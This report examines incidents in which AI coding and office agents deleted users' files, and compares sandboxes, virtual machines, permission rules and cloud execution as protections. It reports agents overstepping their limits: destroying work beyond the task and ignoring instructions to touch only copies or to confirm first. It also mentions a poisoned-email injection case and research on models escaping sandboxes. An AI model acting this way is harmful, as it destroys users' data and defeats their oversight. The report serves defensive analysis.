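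Guillemot's data was actually deleted. "It's all gone," he wrote on 26 August, in a post that Campbell (2026) relays. Tom's Hardware reports that he lost his entire data folder and one week of work. That he lost only a week of work suggests he had older work stored elsewhere, perhaps in an online repository, but it is unclear how much he recovered.

The September case is the best documented technically. A developer whom the agent addressed as Craig was writing software to analyse historical data on stock options. He told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, then correct and test the copies. Cross quotes his instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of his eleven tasks went well. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test area that contained 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that holds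 nothing itself and points to another place on the disk. These junctions pointed to Craig's working files.

When the agent cleared the test area, it did not recognise the junctions and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files. Some 7,300 were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were working files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that this took just over 100 seconds. The agent could also reach Craig's local Git history and wrecked it. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their stored contents were gone. People on Reddit suggested recovery software and shadow copies, but it is unclear whether either helped.

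William Baude is a constitutional scholar who heads an institute at the University of Chicago Law School, according to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026). On 4 November he asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message, which Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reproduces in translation, in which Claude said it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the current term and all the class notes from 2023 in the top-level folder, and had not yet restored them. It asked whether he could recover them through Dropbox or whether it should try. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) adds that Claude had found only one wrong reference, between pages 484 and 485, and had not made the changes he wanted. Baude restored everything through Dropbox.

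The last column of the table is inference. Nobody has rerun these tasks with the protection in place.

| Case | Request | What the agent could reach | Data back? | What would probably have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov, investor (February) | Organise a desktop and delete temporary files | The desktop, with the photos on it | Yes, through iCloud with Apple's help | Moving files to the Trash instead of deleting them |
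| Meta safety director (February) | Unclear, but with an order to confirm before acting | Her real inbox | Unclear | Mail access that excludes deletion |
| Developer on Reddit (August) | Make a backup | The whole user profile | Unclear | The computer's own backup program, running separately from the agent |
| Guillemot, developer (August) | Write a clean-up script | His home directory | Unclear | Testing the script in a container or virtual machine without his files |
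| Craig, developer (September) | Correct and test copies of files | The originals, through the junctions | Unclear | Permission to read the originals but not change them, or a Git copy on another server |
| Baude, law professor (November) | Update page numbers | His notes and syllabus | Yes, through Dropbox | Working on copies, although Dropbox had already limited the damage |

Someone competent has to set up a container or a read-only folder, while a vendor can make its agent move deleted files to the Trash. A copy of the files that the agent can't reach would have limited the damage in all five cases that involved files, and it is the protection a non-expert user can most easily arrange alone.

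### Harmless requests and ignored instructions

Little in the requests suggested that data would be lost. Baude wanted new page numbers and the developer on Reddit wanted a backup, and neither job involves deleting anything the user made. The backup failed when the agent tried to remove what it took for its own mistake. Craig's files were lost while the agent was clearing a test area, and Guillemot's whole project was a cleanup.

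Telling people to be careful when they ask an agent to delete things isn't enough, because an agent may create and then delete temporary files during almost any long task, and the user can't tell from the request when this will happen. A programmer might guess, but someone who asks an agent to add page numbers has no reason to think about deletion.

Two of the victims had sensibly set limits for their agents. The Meta director told the agent to ask for confirmation, and Craig ruled out changes to the originals. Craig's agent may have understood him correctly, but it was wrong about what was in the folders and seems to have taken the files it deleted for copies. More obedience wouldn't have prevented that. Cross concludes that denying an agent write access to a file protects the file more reliably than asking the agent not to touch it, but non-expert users often can't deny access.

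### What Baude was using

"Claude" is the name of a family of models, a chat app and several agents, so the implications of Baude's case depend on which product was involved. According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files. If Cowork deleted a year of lecture notes while its user was at lunch, that protection either failed or did not apply.

It is not known whether Baude was using Cowork. Cross reports that neither the model nor the interface he used has been made public. Sina's article mentions OpenClaw as an example of an agent that works on local files, but does not say that Baude had it. Govorit Moskva's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* calls the exchange a conversation with a chatbot, a description that fits nearly every Claude product.

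An approval prompt would have waited on the screen until Baude returned, but he found the files already deleted. He may have been using Claude Code or another product in a mode that doesn't ask, or he may have been using Cowork and have approved deletions before he left. The agent may also have destroyed the files in a way the prompt doesn't cover, such as overwriting them. The syllabus was in Word's old .doc format, which agents often convert before they work on it. If the agent deleted the originals while cleaning up converted files, that would fit what he described. But this is speculation, and the case isn't evidence for or against Cowork's deletion prompt until Baude or Anthropic names the product.

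The notes that disappeared may have been the ones Baude wanted updated. If so, limiting the agent to the right folder would have saved at most the syllabus, because the agent needed access to the notes to do the task.

### What it took to get the files back

Of the six, only Davidov and Baude are known to have recovered their files, both through a consumer cloud service. They had already put their files in a synced folder, and the service had kept the deleted ones. Neither seems to have used the folder to guard against an agent's mistake.

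Recovering files from cloud sync requires much less of the user than any item in the standard security advice, but the files have to be in the synced folder before the accident. Free plans hold only a few gigabytes, so 15 years of photos would normally need a paid one. The user also has to know that deleted files are recoverable, or find someone who does. Davidov needed help from Apple's support staff with the recovery feature that came with his account.

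The user also has to notice the damage in time. Both men noticed almost at once, Baude because the agent told him. If it had changed the wrong page numbers in forty files without telling him, he might not have noticed until he was teaching the following autumn, long after an ordinary plan would have discarded the earlier versions. Version history is good at undoing large losses but much weaker against small errors that nobody sees.

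Cross may be too confident in writing that the Dropbox history was well outside anything Claude could touch. Claude offered to attempt the recovery itself. The offer doesn't prove that it had access to Baude's Dropbox account, but if it could have restored files there, it might also have been able to delete them permanently. People who connect an agent to their cloud storage so that it can find documents may be giving it access to their only safe copy.

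### Skilled victims

Four of the six victims were technically skilled. One works on AI safety, and another was building a sandbox when the accident happened. Expertise didn't prevent these losses, but it may still offer some protection.

The reported cases can't show whether expertise protects users from data loss. Developers use agents more than other people do, give them longer and riskier jobs, and let them run commands, so they would have more accidents even if their skill made each task safer. They also know where to post about those accidents. To find out whether expertise helps, someone would have to compare losses among skilled and unskilled users who gave the same agent similar work and access.

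We can still draw the weaker conclusion that expertise protects people only when they use it. Guillemot surely knew how to test a dangerous script on a machine without his files, just as Willison knows what he is doing when he turns off Claude Code's permission checks. Skill can even lead people to remove a protection. Guillemot thought Fable's check for running agents was too complicated and was confident enough to overrule it. A beginner would probably have accepted the longer version. The check concerned other agents' files, so it might not have prevented this accident, but the same confidence could easily lead an expert to overrule a safeguard that mattered.

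Experts' computers also have more unusual setups than other people's. Craig's accident involved a test folder with 614 junctions. Few law professors have a folder like that, so the accident is unlikely to happen to them in that form.

The two people who got everything back were a law professor and an investor, not professional developers. Two cases prove nothing, but there is a plausible explanation. People who write documents and take photos often keep them in a folder that syncs automatically. Developers often keep their projects out of such folders, because sync programs handle thousands of constantly changing small files badly, and use Git instead. Git protects their work from an agent only if they regularly send a copy to another server. An ordinary synced folder may therefore protect against deletion better than Git without those regular copies.

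### What such reports cannot show

The number of reported cases is almost no help in estimating how likely an accident is, because the reports don't count the people who used agents without one. OpenAI's agents had more than 35 million weekly users by the end of September. If one user in a million lost important files each week, that would be 35 cases a week from OpenAI's products alone, and hardly any would reach a newspaper. The six cases here could reflect either a very rare problem or a fairly common one.

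The six cases also aren't enough to rank the vendors. Five involve Claude and one involves OpenClaw. That could mean that Claude is more likely than its rivals to lose data, or that more of the people who post about such losses use Claude to work on their own files.

Most of the facts come from the victims, who learned much of what they know from the agent. Baude's evidence, for example, is a screenshot of Claude's message. A model writes its explanation of a mistake afterwards, and that explanation can be plausible but wrong. Some details are also inconsistent. Guillemot's post blamed Fable, while Tom's Hardware says that Opus 4.8 ran the test that caused the loss. The developer on Reddit wrote that the agent had wiped the "entire drive", but the command he quoted covers only his profile folder. Craig's post has since disappeared from Reddit, possibly because it contained a photo of a screen,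 and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified Craig's story.

The wide coverage of Baude's case adds little to this, because it all goes back to one man's posts. Articles appeared in Chinese, Arabic, Polish and Russian within days, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* was an early one in English. Repetition can also introduce errors. In PC Format's translation, Claude says the files could not be restored, while in Sina's it says they had not been restored yet, which fits much better with its offer to try.

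Losses are more likely to become news when the person affected has an audience, as a well-known professor, a venture capitalist and a director at Meta do. The unknown developers got attention for other reasons, and it probably helped that their agents wrote funny messages that made good headlines, such as "Sorry, typo" and one telling Craig to stop and read because the agent had broken something. A retired teacher who loses a folder of recipes and gets a dull error message will probably tell only her family, so her loss will go unreported.

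Ridicule may keep others from reporting lost data, and it seems especially likely to deter people who already feel that they don't understand computers. Craig's post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and according to a bot's summary of them, the community had torn him apart for ignoring basic development practices. Many people online also blamed Crane for what happened at PocketOS.

The reports are still useful because one reliable case is enough to prove that a kind of accident can happen, and several describe a mechanism that others can check. For example, anyone with a Windows computer can create a junction and see whether an agent follows it. But the reports can't show how much effort each kind of accident deserves compared with the others.

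#### Attempts to count

The available counts don't measure how often AI agents lose people's data. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from all kinds of AI. Davidov's case is incident 1,441, and its entry relies on a single news article and describes the events as alleged. If a later incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the editors treat it as a "variant" rather than listing it separately, so further cases of Cowork deleting a family's photos might not add to the total.

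According to a headline from Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station, The Guardian reported in August that cases of AI "sabotage" had almost doubled. Sabotage implies intent, so the term would exclude accidents such as a mistaken path or a misread folder. Even if accidental losses doubled over a similar period, the risk to each user could have fallen, because the number of people using OpenAI's agents more than tripled between July and the end of September.

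Vendors are in a much better position to count these losses. Anthropic has already sorted a large sample of Cowork sessions by type of work. It could search a similar sample for deletions that the user then complained about or tried to reverse, and divide the count by the number of sessions. This would miss losses that people noticed only later, and it would depend on a company publishing unflattering figures about its own product. But it would give a rate of loss and include people who never post anything online.

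## Isolating the agent on the user's own computer

An agent can only delete or leak what it can reach. Isolation reduces that reach by putting a boundary between the agent and the rest of the computer. The boundary doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the operating system blocks the agent from deleting a file, the file remains whether the agent misread a folder name or followed a stranger's instructions.

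The table lists five main ways people can draw this boundary on equipment they own, roughly from weakest to strongest. The kernel, as used in the table, is the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file or a network connection. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from the host computer.

| Form of isolation | What enforces the boundary | What crosses it | What the user must set up |
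|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | File permissions, which the operating system checks for each account | Shared folders, files open to every account, and the internet | A second account without administrator rights, and the agent installed in it |
| Operating-system rules on one process | The kernel, which refuses file and network requests that break the rules | Whatever the rules allow, which may include reading all the user's files | Nothing if the vendor wrote the rules, otherwise a rules file |
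| Container | The same kernel, which gives the agent its own view of files and processes | Shared folders, open network ports, and attacks on flaws in the kernel | A container program, and settings for folders and network |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor | Shared folders, a shared clipboard, and network connections | Virtualization software, a second operating system, and enough memory for both |
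| Separate computer | Physical separation | The home network, and any account the agent is signed in to | Another machine to buy, install and update |

The order is only rough, because the settings can matter more than the type of boundary. OpenAI engineer Wiesen notes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users cannot read one another's profile folders by default. Running the agent under a second account therefore hides the owner's documents from it, while restricting a process under the owner's account may leave them readable. A virtual machine that shares the whole home folder may protect less than either. The categories also overlap, since a container on a Mac or a Windows PC usually runs inside a Linux virtual machine.

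The main technical difference is whether the agent shares the host's kernel. It does in a process sandbox or a container, so a flaw in that kernel can let the agent out. A virtual machine has a separate kernel, and an attacker who takes that over still has to get past the hypervisor. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) cites research on language models learning to escape sandboxes as a reason for planning "micro-VMs", small virtual machines that start quickly and use few resources.

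### Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork's desktop version is an example of isolation that the vendor sets up, because the app comes with a virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the virtual machine uses Apple's virtualization software on a Mac and Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows. Individuals and companies get the same virtual machine on every plan.

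Anthropic has drawn the boundary in two different places. In March 2026 Pluto Security, a security company, took the Mac app apart and found the agent itself running inside a Linux virtual machine with 4 GB of memory. The machine's main service had full administrator rights, but only inside the virtual machine. Each time the machine started, it formatted a fresh disk for the session. Its firewall had no rules, but programs inside could not open network connections directly. They had to use a proxy on the Mac, which checked each address against a list.

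Anthropic's overview describes the later desktop design, in which only commands and code run in the virtual machine. The agent loop runs directly on the user's computer, as do the tools that read and write files in connected folders, the tool that fetches web pages, and any local add-ons. Anthropic's app checks file requests against the list of folders the user has connected.

The protection for the same documents therefore depends on how the agent tries to reach them. If it runs a command to open an unconnected folder, the hypervisor blocks access. If it uses its file tool, only the app's own checks block access. Those checks may work well, but a bug in them would expose files that the hypervisor would have protected. The split also makes the product more dependable, because the file and web tools keep working when the virtual machine fails to start. Commands then return an error, which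 is the right choice because running them on the host would remove the protection without the user noticing.

Anthropic has since moved most of Cowork's work to its own servers, but the desktop design shows how much even careful local isolation fails to cover. Browser control and computer use both ran outside the virtual machine. Pluto Security found that the agent's Chrome tabs had their own group but shared the owner's cookies, so the separation was only visual. The researchers also saw Anthropic turn on computer use remotely, without an app update, so what the isolation covers can change without the user doing anything.

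Information also leaked out of the virtual machine. Pluto Security found full records of the agent's tool calls in logs on the Mac that other programs could open. These records could include the contents of files the agent had read, and some of the logs remained after the user deleted the session. Security software on the computer could not inspect the virtual machine. In PromptArmor's January test, reported by Security Boulevard, the file left through a channel the virtual machine allowed, so a virtual machine does not fully isolate the agent if it permits any way out.

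### Tidying the desktop from inside a virtual machine

Suppose the user from the first example types "tidy my desktop and delete temporary files" into the version of Cowork that Pluto Security examined. The agent might make the same mistake, as follows:

1. The agent asks for access to the Desktop folder. The user agrees, because nobody can tidy a desktop without opening it.
2. The app makes the folder available inside the virtual machine at a path such as `/sessions/<name>/mnt/Desktop`. This is the real folder under another name, and any change to it is a change to the user's files.
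3. The agent lists the contents, moves the screenshots and decides that the folder called "temp" is rubbish.
4. It runs `rm -r` on "temp". The virtual machine passes the deletion on to the Mac, and the folder disappears from the user's desktop.

The isolation worked correctly throughout. Apart from the folder shared with the virtual machine, the agent could not reach anything on the Mac, including the Documents folder, the saved passwords and macOS itself. If it had instead run a destructive command on the system files it could see, it would have damaged only a disposable Linux machine, and the user would have lost nothing.

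A virtual machine can protect almost all the files on a computer and still leave the most valuable ones exposed, because they may be in the folder the user connects to the agent. People connect a folder because something in it needs work, so it tends to contain things they use and care about. Davidov's photos, for example, were apparently on the desktop he wanted organised. Family photos can't be replaced the way an operating system can be reinstalled, unless the user stored a copy somewhere else.

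Isolation can make a deletion harder to undo. The Mac's Trash is outside the Desktop folder, so a command in the virtual machine can't put a file there unless the app provides a way. Pluto Security also found that a warning before destructive commands was turned off inside the machine. Turning it off makes sense for a disposable disk but not for the user's own folder. Anthropic promises that Cowork asks before permanently deleting files, which should protect the user if the prompt appears before every command that can destroy a file.

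A vendor could do better by having the agent work on a copy of the user's files. Cowork, for example, could duplicate the Desktop, let the agent tidy the duplicate, and replace the original only after the user had looked at the result. Recent Macs can duplicate a folder almost instantly because their file system stores extra data only for the parts that later change. The user would have to check whether their files were still there, which is much easier than judging an `rm` command.

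Users can make a cruder version themselves by creating a new folder, copying in the files that need work, and connecting only that folder. This takes no technical skill and works with any agent that respects folder limits. It suits numbering pages or editing a spreadsheet better than tidying a cluttered desktop, because the user has to move the results back afterwards.

### Codex's rules on each command

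OpenAI's Codex protects a user's computer without a full virtual machine. The operating system runs each command, and any program the command starts, with reduced permissions. In the default permissions mode, commands can read files almost anywhere but can write only in the workspace, the folder where the user is running Codex, and they have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, these limits apply automatically.

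On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing feature that comes with macOS, so the user has nothing to install. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex on Linux used two kernel features, Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network connections. OpenAI now tells Linux users to first install an extra package by typing a command.

Windows was harder. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex do anything. He looked at three features already in Windows and rejected them all:

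- **AppContainer** suits apps that know in advance which files they need. Codex may run any program a developer has installed.
- **Windows Sandbox** is a disposable virtual machine with strong isolation. But it opens a separate, empty desktop, away from the user's files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.
- **Integrity labels** mark files and programs by how far Windows trusts them. Marking the workspace as low-trust would have let Codex write there, but also every other low-trust program on the computer.

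Wiesen's first version created an artificial identity for the sandbox. Windows allowed a write only if both the real user and this identity had permission. The design needed no administrator rights, but it blocked internet access only by giving programs false connection settings, which a malicious program could ignore. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts and uses firewall rules to block one of those accounts from the internet. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which the owner of a home PC usually has.

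An OpenAI engineer needed two designs and several new programs to build this boundary. It would be unreasonable to expect non-expert users to build it by following a safety guide, but they can click "Yes" once on the installer's permission prompt.

The rules limit writing much more than reading. A new Windows account can't normally open the owner's profile folder, but Codex's setup gives its accounts read access to it because Wiesen's team wanted the agent to see what the user can see. The results of a command go to a model that runs in the cloud. Cutting off the command's internet access makes it harder for malicious code to send a tax return to a stranger, but the agent can still read the return and pass its contents to OpenAI.

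A user who wants to prevent that can write a permission profile, a feature that OpenAI's *Permissions* still labels as beta. The rule can be as short as `"~/Documents" = "deny"`. But a user could easily write a correct rule and get no protection from it, because they must also put it in the right section of a settings file and select the profile. Even then, if any file that Codex loads still contains an older sandbox setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the profile.

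Codex's default gives roughly the same protection against deletion as Cowork's virtual machine. If the Desktop is the workspace, the agent can still delete "temp", but the kernel blocks deletions outside the workspace. A limit like this would probably have saved Guillemot's home directory, unless he had made it the workspace. It might have saved Craig's originals too, because Windows checks the permissions of the file itself, even when a command reaches it through a junction.

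Wiesen's design also denies the agent write access to the hidden folder where Git keeps a project's history, so the agent can damage the current files but not the history needed to restore them. Makers of consumer agents could copy this by keeping earlier versions of documents in a folder that the agent can't change.

The default protections are also easy to turn off. In the Codex app, the user can choose "Full access" from a menu below the message box, which removes the file and network limits and the approval prompts together. A person who is tired of blocked tasks could do this without understanding what protection they were losing.

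### A ready-made sandbox for OpenClaw

OpenClaw's own sandbox is off by default. NVIDIA offers a package called NemoClaw that runs the agent inside a different sandbox, OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH*, OpenShell combines a container with Landlock. The agent can write only to its own folder and temporary storage, the main system folders are read-only, and the agent runs without administrator rights.

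NemoClaw sets these limits when it creates the sandbox, and the agent can't change them while it runs. If the agent follows a malicious instruction to loosen its file permissions, the attempt will fail. This design avoids the weakness of Aegis4All, the add-on that relied on OpenClaw to improve its own settings.

NemoClaw presumably couldn't tidy the user's desktop, because the user's files are outside the sandbox. Someone would have to share the folder first, and then the agent could delete "temp" again. The user also has to know that NemoClaw exists and choose it over ordinary OpenClaw. NVIDIA's explanation is for people who already worry about SSH keys (files used to log in to other computers), so it is unlikely to reach someone who installed OpenClaw after watching a video.

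Windows users may have an easier way to isolate an agent. In June 2026, Microsoft announced a companion app that sets up OpenClaw and uses containment built for Windows. Running a normal installer is much more realistic for a non-expert than following a container guide, but the app's protection depends on the limits its makers chose.

### What Windows and macOS build in

Microsoft has two overlapping systems for agents. It described the older one, the agent workspace, in October 2025. An agent gets its own standard Windows account and desktop, and works there while the owner uses the computer. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promises to defend the workspace's underlying boundaries under its usual rules for security fixes, which suggests it would repair a way through them rather than dismiss it as expected behaviour.

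The workspace is off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that an administrator can turn it on with a switch in Settings for everyone who uses the computer. A non-expert could manage the switch but might misunderstand what it does. It creates the separate account and also lets agents request read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders, where many people keep nearly all the files they would hate to lose.

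Later test versions ask for consent first, and the owner can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. The choice seems to cover all six folders together, so someone who wants help sorting their music would have to share their documents too. When Microsoft last updated the page, in December 2025, the workspace was still a preview for testers of early Windows versions.

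Microsoft's newer system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), is more developed. An agent's developer lists the files and network addresses the agent needs, and MXC picks a suitable form of isolation to enforce the list. One option restricts a single process. Another gives the agent a separate account and session, much like the agent workspace. In June, Microsoft warned developers that some of the rules were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat them as a security boundary. At that stage, MXC on Windows could not yet block a named folder inside a permitted one or filter internet addresses.

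Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) left preview in October. In *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, Millward (2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and OpenShell among the agents that support it, and expects Claude Code to follow. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, argues that an agent "cannot be its own security authority", so Microsoft keeps the rules where the agent can't edit them.

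According to the announcement, developers and IT administrators write the rules. A home user is neither, so they get whatever limits the agent's developer wrote. This is mostly sensible, because the developer knows what the program needs and the user doesn't. But the user can't see how strict the limits are. Two agents could both support MXC even if one can open only a single folder and the other can open the whole profile. A non-expert would learn more from an installer that plainly lists the folders the agent can change than from the name of the technology.

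Apple mostly supplies isolation tools that other companies build into their products. Codex uses Seatbelt, Cowork uses Apple's virtualization software, and MXC uses Seatbelt on Macs. Mac owners benefit from these tools only if they choose an app that uses them.

Mac and Windows owners can create a second account without using a terminal. They add a standard user in the system settings, sign in to it and install the agent there. The agent then can't normally open documents or use saved logins from the main account. The owner has to switch accounts and pass files through a shared folder, which is a nuisance. A second account is also weaker protection than a separate computer, but it is free.

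| Protection | On by default? | Could a non-expert turn it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork's virtual machine | Yes, in the desktop design | They don't need to |
| Codex's sandbox | Yes, though Windows needs an administrator's approval and Linux an extra package | Yes on a Mac or Windows PC, probably not on Linux |
| NemoClaw | Only for people who install it in place of ordinary OpenClaw | Probably not without help |
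| Windows agent workspace | No | Yes, if they have a test version of Windows and administrator rights |
| MXC | Only in agents whose developers use it | No, but they can choose an agent that supports it |
| Second user account | No | Yes, with plain instructions |

### Whether running without a virtual machine is reckless

Some security professionals, such as Wilson, the Risky Business editor, would not run an agent outside a virtual machine. The argument is that nobody can predict everything an agent will do with its inherited access, so a responsible user should assume it will at some point try to do the worst thing it can, and choose a boundary that would still contain it. Under process rules or in a container, the agent still shares a kernel with the host, so on this view neither is strong enough.

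The opposing view is that backups and simpler safeguards are enough for ordinary people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. People who can't configure a sandbox will probably share too much with it or stop using it. A backup needs less upkeep and can restore the one folder that a virtual machine leaves exposed. None of the six reported losses seems to have involved an agent breaking out of a sandbox.

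The reply is convincing about deletion but not about theft, because no backup can undo theft. Preventing theft requires limiting what the agent can read or where it can send data. Cowork's virtual machine limits what commands can read, while Codex by default relies more on blocking commands from the internet. Someone who keeps good backups but runs an unconfined agent on their main account has neither protection.

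The strict view also puts too much weight on virtualization. A virtual machine that has the Documents folder, an open network connection and control of the owner's real browser offers little protection for what most people care about. Codex's rules, with one small workspace and no internet access, may well be safer. Using a well-designed process sandbox and keeping a backup does not seem reckless, although it does seem reckless for someone who understands the risk to give an agent their whole account with no enforced limit.

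A virtual machine is less work for a non-expert when someone else builds it. Cowork's users got one by installing an app, so the argument about upkeep hardly applied to them. A second account and an external drive would probably protect non-experts better than a virtual machine they had to build themselves, because they could tell whether the account and the drive were working.

The case for the strict view would be much stronger if agents began breaking out of ordinary sandboxes on people's own computers. The difference between a shared kernel and a separate one would then matter even to someone who only wanted an agent to tidy their desktop. A vendor that already manages the sandbox could move its users to micro-VMs in an update, but people who had built their own sandbox from a guide would have to learn about the problem and start again.

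## Running the agent on the vendor's servers

A vendor can also run the agent in a managed cloud sandbox, a temporary environment on the vendor's servers that the vendor creates, patches and deletes. The user doesn't have to install a container, write firewall rules or remember updates, which removes most of the work in the standard security advice. Any damage the agent does to the environment disappears when the vendor deletes it.

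An agent on the vendor's servers suits tasks that need only the public web, such as comparing flights. But people mostly want help with their own files and accounts, so a cloud agent needs access to those to be useful.

### Cowork's move to the cloud

When Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026, it ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. On 7 July the company made the cloud the default. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) noted that desktop users could still switch back to local processing.

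On 6 October, people on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans lost that choice. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that all their new tasks run in the cloud and that the setting "Only on your computer" is gone. For anyone still using that setting, new tasks switched to the cloud the next time they opened the app. They saw a notice but could not switch back. Tasks already under way stayed on the computer so people could finish them.

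Users who had never opened the settings probably noticed nothing in October, because their new tasks had run in the cloud since the summer. The change affected people who had chosen to work locally, many of whom presumably cared where their files went.

In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, Willison (2026) quotes Rieseberg, an Anthropic employee, explaining that users "didn't love the disk, battery, and performance cost" of the virtual machine, or the fact that closing the laptop stopped the work. The problems he listed were all about convenience, and running the agent in the cloud solves them. People can start a task at their desk and check it from a phone, scheduled tasks run with every device switched off, and people who can't install the desktop app can use Cowork too.

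Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists smaller, everyday drawbacks: users can search past sessions only by title, very large files may be slow, and working files that Claude doesn't hand over are lost when the session ends.

Individuals who want new tasks to stay on their own computer now have to use Claude Code. To move a Cowork task there, they download its data, unzip it, open the folder in Claude Code and type `/port-task-data`. This is a strange requirement for people who were promised a product for those who can't code, and Craig was using Claude Code when he lost his files. Existing users of another feature, Dispatch, can still send jobs from a phone to their own desktop, but Anthropic has closed it to new users. Organisations have more choice, because their existing desktop installations can keep working locally and their administrators can turn off cloud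 sessions.

Anthropic has given conflicting accounts of what happened to individuals' older scheduled tasks. Its guide to using Cowork on different devices says that they moved to the cloud automatically, while its *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that those created before 6 October still run on the device. If the first account is right, a weekly task that reads a folder of client files now sends those files to Anthropic's servers.

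### One session from creation to removal

Suppose the user with the cluttered Mac types "tidy my desktop and delete temporary files" once more, this time into the cloud version of Cowork. The desktop app is open and the user has connected the Desktop folder. Anthropic's architecture overview and help pages suggest the following course:

1. Anthropic creates a sandbox for this session alone. The agent loop runs inside it, along with any code the agent writes. The sandbox can't connect to private network addresses, so the agent's code can't probe the user's router or the other computers in the house.
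2. The agent asks what is on the Desktop. The request travels through Anthropic's servers to the desktop app, which checks that the user has connected the folder and allowed this kind of action. If the app were closed, the session would carry on without the files.
3. The agent wants to look inside a document to see whether it is temporary. The app sends a copy of that one file to the cloud, and commands in the sandbox work on the copy.
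4. If the agent's code needs something from the internet, its traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows only listed addresses and which the agent can't reconfigure. If the agent needs the user's email, Anthropic's servers call the email service, and the login token never enters the sandbox.
5. The agent decides to delete "temp". It sends another request to the desktop app, which can change the real folder. Cowork's deletion prompt should appear first.
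6. The session ends and Anthropic destroys the sandbox. The conversation and the finished work stay in the user's Claude account. When the user deletes the task, it disappears from their history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*.

Step 5 is better than its local equivalent because a stray `rm -r` in the cloud deletes only a copy, while in the local virtual machine it deleted the user's real files. Deleting the real files requires a separate request to the desktop app, so Anthropic can ask the user first or move the folder to the Trash instead.

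Bad edits are harder to catch than deletions. An agent can garble its copy of a document and then save it over the original, and a prompt about deletion may never appear because nothing has been deleted. Users still need a backup or version history to recover the original.

The design also gives non-expert users an unusually simple control, because quitting the desktop app ends the session's access to their computer. They don't have to understand networks to do this, and they can see whether the app is running. Quitting doesn't help during a task that needs local files, but it means users don't have to leave those files accessible overnight.

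### What isolation does not limit

Code that runs on Anthropic's servers can't read folders the user hasn't connected or attack a computer on the home network. Anthropic's warning that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does", only where its code runs, therefore understates the sandbox's protection if taken literally.

The warning holds for everything the user has allowed. Connected folders, email, the browser and computer use are deliberate routes out of the sandbox. The proxy in step 4 covers only part of the agent's internet access. Anthropic says its network restrictions don't apply to web search, web page fetching, connectors (links that let the agent act in an online service) or Claude in Chrome.

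A stronger sandbox would not help against the poisoned email with instructions to transfer $1,000, because the attack doesn't require any code to run in the sandbox. The agent reads the email through a connector and, if the attack works, makes the transfer through another connector or a signed-in browser.

The table compares the cloud with Cowork's own local virtual machine. The contrast with an unconfined agent on a laptop would be much greater.

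| Effect of the move | Harm | Cowork on the user's computer | Cowork in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | A command ruins system files | It ruins the virtual machine | It ruins a sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Removed | Malicious code breaks out of the sandbox | It reaches the user's computer | It reaches Anthropic's systems |
| Removed | The agent's code attacks other devices at home | The virtual machine's network rules have to stop it | The sandbox can't reach private addresses |
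| Left | The agent deletes or spoils files in a connected folder | Possible | Possible while the desktop app is open |
| Left | The agent misuses an account or a website | Possible | Possible |
| Added | The vendor holds copies of whole files | Not normally | Yes, for files the task needed |
| Added | A task goes wrong while nobody is there | Only while the computer is awake | At any hour |

The harms marked as removed can return through the desktop app, because local add-ons and computer use still act directly on the user's own machine. When a user turns these on, the agent's code remains well isolated, but the rest of what the agent does is much less so.

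The security gain is fairly small for somebody who was already using Cowork's virtual machine, but large for somebody who would otherwise run OpenClaw under their own account.

### The privacy cost

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Cowork nur noch in der Cloud* that even in a local session, whatever the model read went to Anthropic. Since October, the files themselves and all the work on them go there too.

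Running an agent in the cloud can send far more of the user's data to the vendor than running it locally. Suppose a landlord wants the total of one column in a spreadsheet of tenants. A local agent could run a short script over the file and send the model little more than the total. If the agent runs in the cloud, the desktop app first uploads the whole spreadsheet, including the tenants' names and arrears, even if those details never reach the model.

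Those copies remain after the sandbox is gone, and according to Cornelißen they are deleted only when the user deletes the session. Anthropic's general rules for consumer plans then allow 30 days for deletion, but the company can keep material flagged by its automatic safety checks for up to two years and, if the user has agreed to help improve its models, de-identified data for up to five years. Cornelißen could not find a clear statement on whether fetched files count as chat content for training, and sensibly assumes that they do.

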